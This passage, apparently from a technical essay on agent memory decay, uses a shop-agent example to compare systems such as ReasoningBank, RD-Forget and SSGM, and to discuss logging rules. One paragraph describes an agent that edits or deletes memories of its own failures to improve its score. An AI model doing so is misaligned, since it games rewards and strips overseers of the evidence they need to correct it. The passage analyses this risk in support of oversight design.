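The agent also loses the reason for decisions it made under the rule. It gave up on supplier B because of the supposed limit, and the shop may have paid more elsewhere ever since. If the owner later finds out that there is no limit, someone should reconsider supplier B, but they need a record of the rule and of what the agent did because of it to know that.

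Decay can also mislead the operator, the person or company that runs the agent, about how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent writes 200 rules in three months, 20 of them false, and decay removes 14 of the false rules and 60 of the true ones. An operator who checks the remaining 126 finds 6 false ones and estimates an error rate of about 5%, although the agent still gets 10% of its rules wrong. The estimate would be right if decay removed true and false rules at the same rate. So the better decay corrects errors, the more the operator underestimates how often the agent makes them, and the operator may trust the agent with larger payments than it should handle.

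### How a correction fades before the error

An agent can lose a correction and keep the error. Suppose the shop agent uses MemoryBank's formula, R = e^(−t/S), and deletes a record when R falls below 0.1. On March 1 the agent writes the rule about the $100 limit, which it then retrieves whenever it plans a large order. On March 12 the payment provider explains that a network fault caused the timeout, and the agent records this in a separate note. The note doesn't mention limits or order sizes, so a search for payment limits doesn't return it.

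| Date | What happens | R of the false rule | R of the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | The agent writes the rule | 1.00 | – |
| March 3 | Large order; the agent retrieves the rule | 0.14, then back to 1 | – |
| March 6 | Large order; the agent retrieves the rule | 0.22, then back to 1 | – |
| March 10 | Large order; the agent retrieves the rule | 0.26, then back to 1 | – |
| March 12 | The agent writes the correction | 0.61 | 1.00 |
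| March 14 | Large order; the agent retrieves the rule | 0.37, then back to 1 | 0.14 |
| March 15 | No orders | 0.82 | 0.05 (deleted) |
| March 24 | Large order; the agent retrieves the rule | 0.14, then back to 1 | – |

The correction lasts less than three days. By March 14 the rule has a strength of 5, so it can go more than eleven days without use.

An agent can also forget a correction that works. Suppose it deletes the rule, pays large orders in one go, and keeps a warning that a timeout doesn't mean there is a limit. It needs the warning only when a payment times out, which happens about once every 100 days in the earlier example. If it deletes any record that goes unused for 30 days, there is a 74% chance that the warning will be gone by the next timeout.

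*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents that save users' false claims in their notes, and shows that where a correction is stored matters. With the program Hermes-Agent, taking a claim back in conversation lowered the later failure rate on related questions only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while telling the agent to edit its notes lowered it to 30.3%. A second program, OpenClaw, gave similar results. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of editing, so the edits presumably helped by adding doubts or qualifications. If an agent stored such a qualification as a separate record and later forgot it, the false claim would remain unqualified.

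A designer could exempt corrections from decay, or attach each correction to the record it corrects so that the agent always retrieves and refreshes the two together.

### Whether records of failure help

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of learning from failure. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. The agent then writes a few short lessons, listing strategies if it succeeded and pitfalls to avoid if it failed. Before a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

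Ouyang and colleagues compared three kinds of memory on online shopping tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and completed 39.0% of the tasks when it had no memory.

| What the memory stores | From successes only | From successes and failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs of past tasks (Synapse) | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Routines extracted from logs (AWM) | 44.4% | 42.2% |
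| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Records of failures helped when the agent turned them into warnings, but slightly hurt a system built to store successful routines. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that agents imitate the cases they retrieve, since an agent may repeat a failed attempt that was stored as an ordinary example.

The evidence is thin, however. ReasoningBank's gain of 3.2 points amounts to about six tasks, which could be chance. Adding failures also gave the agent more lessons, so some of the gain may have come from a larger memory. ReasoningBank never deletes a lesson, so the test doesn't show how long a warning remains useful.

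The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, so some of the warnings must have come from tasks that had gone well. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges and found that results were similar when the judge was 70% to 90% accurate, and best when it was perfect. But in the shop, where split payments look like successes, ReasoningBank would probably store splitting as a good strategy and never write a warning about it.

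An agent doesn't have to store the warning itself if it keeps the log of the failure. Anti-Persistence, Wang and colleagues' system, builds its temporary list of mistakes to avoid from logs of failed tasks, with a successful run for contrast if there is one. Its other kinds of guidance draw only on successful runs. If logs faded with disuse, the failed ones would probably fade first, and the agent could no longer write the warnings.

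A person can also supply warnings. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, suggests giving agents records of undesirable actions they never took, so they can recognize when they are starting to do something similar. The shop's owner could add an example of an agent that mistook a timeout for a limit. The shop's agent would need this example as rarely as its own warning, so a decay rule based on use would need an exception for it.

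### The agent's memory and the operator's logs

Decay in an agent's memory needn't affect the operator's logs. The software that runs the shop agent can record every payment request and reply in a separate file that the agent can't change. In December, the owner could still find the $140 payment that got no reply on March 1, even if the agent had forgotten it by the end of March.

Such a log helps the owner investigate, but it doesn't warn the agent unless the agent can read it. It may also show what the agent did but not why. A log of payments would contain two transfers of $90 but no mention of a limit. To connect the transfers to the false rule, the operator has to log the text of every record the agent retrieved. The record's identification number alone isn't enough once decay has deleted the record.

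DeChant proposes using an agent's own memories as an activity log. That would be risky if the memories faded, because the operator would lose evidence whenever the agent forgot. DeChant also argues that agents shouldn't be able to edit their memories. An agent rewarded for the performance its memories showed could improve its score by changing the memories instead of its behavior. An agent that could delete records of its failures could do the same.

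The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Organizations that use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise (*Article 26*, on the AI Act Service Desk website).

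These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030.

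An agent that orders stock for a small shop would probably not count as high-risk. Where the law does apply, the six-month minimum could be too short for an error that takes longer to notice. If a similar agent rejected a supplier in March and nobody questioned the decision until October, the operator could lawfully have deleted the log. Article 12 also doesn't specifically mention an agent's memory. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor oversight or mistakes that nobody repairs properly. Logs of what the agent remembered would fill only part of that gap.

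### Hiding a record without deleting it

A memory system can keep every original record and limit which ones the agent sees. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent did best with its original records. Its accuracy was 76.6% with raw logs, 50.0% with lessons it could only add to, and 43.2% with lessons it rewrote in place. Protecting the lessons from rewriting recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 percentage points lost.

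RD-Forget, Li and Li's system, keeps a permanent archive and selects records anew for each question. In their example, Mira used to work at Acme and now works at Beryl, which is in Lyon. The archive keeps all three facts as they arrived, with any dates or session numbers.

When someone asks a question, a language model called the curator reads the archive and extracts the facts that seem relevant. It assigns each fact to a slot defined by a subject, a relation and a scope. Mira's two employers share a slot because they are competing answers to the same question. Beryl's location has its own slot, so a change of employer doesn't remove it.

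If an older fact has the same slot as a current one, the program then marks the older fact as replaced and stores a link to the newer one. An older fact with no current fact in its slot stays out of the selection but remains in the archive.

Next, the program selects which facts the agent can see. It leaves out Acme when the question is about Mira's current employer, but replaced facts become eligible again when the question is about her previous one. The curator can also retrieve an old fact directly from the archive, because it rereads the archive for every question. If someone asks how Mira's career has changed, the agent can see both employers.

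Finally, the program fits the facts into a limited space. Li and Li describe the ideal selection as

minimize D(Z), subject to Σ c(m) ≤ B

where Z is the set of selected facts and D(Z) is the expected loss of accuracy on this question. The cost c(m) is the length of fact m in tokens plus 8, and B is 2,048. The program doesn't solve this problem exactly. It ranks the facts by the words they share with the question, has a language model put the best ones in order, and adds them until the space runs out.

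RD-Forget has no time-based decay rule, so a correction doesn't disappear because it goes unused. If the shop agent recorded that the payment tool has no limit, that fact would replace the false rule for as long as the archive existed. The note about the network fault would be harder to use because it belongs in a different slot, so the curator would have to infer that it undermines the rule.

Li and Li tested the system with parts switched off, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The tests had 86 questions about a long conversation, 78 about updated facts and 100 that required combining facts from a list with later revisions.

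| Version | Conversation | Updated facts | Combined facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 91.86% | 93.59% | 74.00% |
| Replaced facts stay visible | 68.60% | 60.26% | 51.00% |
| Curator doesn't see the question | 77.91% | 82.05% | 56.00% |
| No shared slots | 86.05% | 89.74% | 64.00% |
| Curator keeps only direct matches | 87.21% | 89.74% | 71.00% |
| Replaced facts can't return | 88.37% | 91.03% | 65.00% |

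Hiding replaced facts made the biggest difference, raising the number of correct answers in the conversation test from 59 to 79. Letting replaced facts return added only three correct answers in that test and two in the update test. These gains are too small to mean much, because two runs of the full system on the conversation questions differed by two answers.

Li and Li prevented replaced facts from being returned, but the curator could still find old facts in the archive. They never tested a version that deleted the originals, so even the larger gain on combined facts shows only that hiding old facts helps. It doesn't show how much the archive contributes.

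The full system also beat ReasoningBank and another memory system, ACE, in every comparison across four models and five sets of questions. But those two systems mainly collect lessons from tasks, so they weren't strong competitors on personal facts that change.

RD-Forget depends heavily on the curator. If the curator puts two unrelated facts in the same slot, the newer one hides the older one even though both are true. In the experiments, the same family of models selected the facts, answered the questions and graded many of the answers. The program recognized questions about the past from their wording and from the tests' question-type labels, which an agent in real use wouldn't have.

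The method also takes a lot of computation. The 2,048-token limit applies only to the final selection, and the curator has to read the history for every question. In one set of tests, Li and Li divided the history into chunks of about 8,000 tokens, so a history of 100,000 tokens would take about 13 chunks. With a history that long, an agent that answers 50 questions a day would process about 5 million tokens a day before writing any answers.

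The archive's replacement links show which fact replaced another, but not whether the old fact was ever true. Mira did once work for Acme, but the $100 payment limit never existed. If the owner asked what the limit had been in early March, the agent could retrieve the replaced rule and answer "$100". To prevent this, the link would have to record whether the world had changed or the agent had made a mistake.

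### Logs and rollback

Lam and colleagues propose a design, SSGM, that permanently keeps both a working memory the agent can change and a log of its raw experience that can only grow. The agent no longer reads records that have gone too long without successful use, but the original events stay in the log. At regular intervals, the system compares the working memory with the log and corrects any differences. The operator can also roll the memory back if the agent's behavior gets much worse.

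Lam and colleagues use a simple bound to argue for regularly comparing the memory with the log. If each update adds at most ε of error to the memory, the total error after T updates is at most T × ε. If the system makes the comparison every N updates, the error is at most about N × ε, plus whatever the comparison fails to remove. With 10,000 updates and a comparison after every 100, the limit falls by a factor of about 100.

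The result assumes that each comparison removes nearly all the accumulated error, which is the hardest part to achieve. In an example from Lam and colleagues, comparing a summary with the log would reveal that "likes mild spicy food" had become "loves very spicy food". But the shop's log fits the false rule quite well, so comparing the two might not remove the rule.

Rollback would remove the rule more reliably, but only if someone had noticed the error. If the owner discovered the mistake on March 31, restoring the memory from February 28 would remove the rule and everything the agent had derived from it, along with a month of true records. The system could rebuild those records from the log, but the owner would first have to add a note explaining the split payments so that the agent didn't infer the limit again.

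SSGM also checks each new record before storing it and rejects any that contradicts a protected set of core facts. This might keep out some mistakes, but if the $100 limit had become a core fact, the check would reject the correction. Lam and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a strict check blocks a real change such as a user's new address. They also expect the checks to slow the agent down, and suggest running some of them in the background. They have not yet built SSGM, so none of this has experimental support.

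### When to delete for good

Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete text. An agent that writes 10,000 words a day produces only about 20 megabytes a year. It is a stronger reason with raw video, which DeChant thinks would often be too large to keep, and on small devices such as the robots that Wu and colleagues had in mind. Searching and reading a large archive can also cost far more than storing it.

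A stronger reason is that an old error may return. Suppose the shop agent searches its memory for how it paid for a similar order last month so that it can pay for one today. RD-Forget could treat this as a question about the past and make the false rule eligible again. A label marking the rule as wrong would help only if the label were correct and the model took it into account.

In Vinayaka's experiment with wrong labels, the model always had the current fact it needed when the program kept every memory, while deletion removed that fact in up to 27.9% of cases. But the wrong labels could still mislead the model, so keeping a record preserves the chance to repair a mistake later but doesn't guarantee a correct answer now.

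Privacy is the best reason to delete a record entirely. DeChant warns that people could use a household robot's memories to spy on one another, that companies could mine agents' memories for commercial information, and that governments could demand access to them. Hiding a record from the agent does nothing to prevent this, so the operator has to delete the archived copy and anything the agent derived from it.

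The operator can sometimes delete private information and still keep evidence of a mistake. Suppose a shop's agent sends a parcel to a customer's old address, and the customer later asks the shop to delete their data. The shop can remove the name, both addresses and the order, and keep a note that on March 20 the agent used an outdated address without checking it. The agent can then use the note to avoid repeating the mistake, and the shop can still count the mistake in the agent's error rate.
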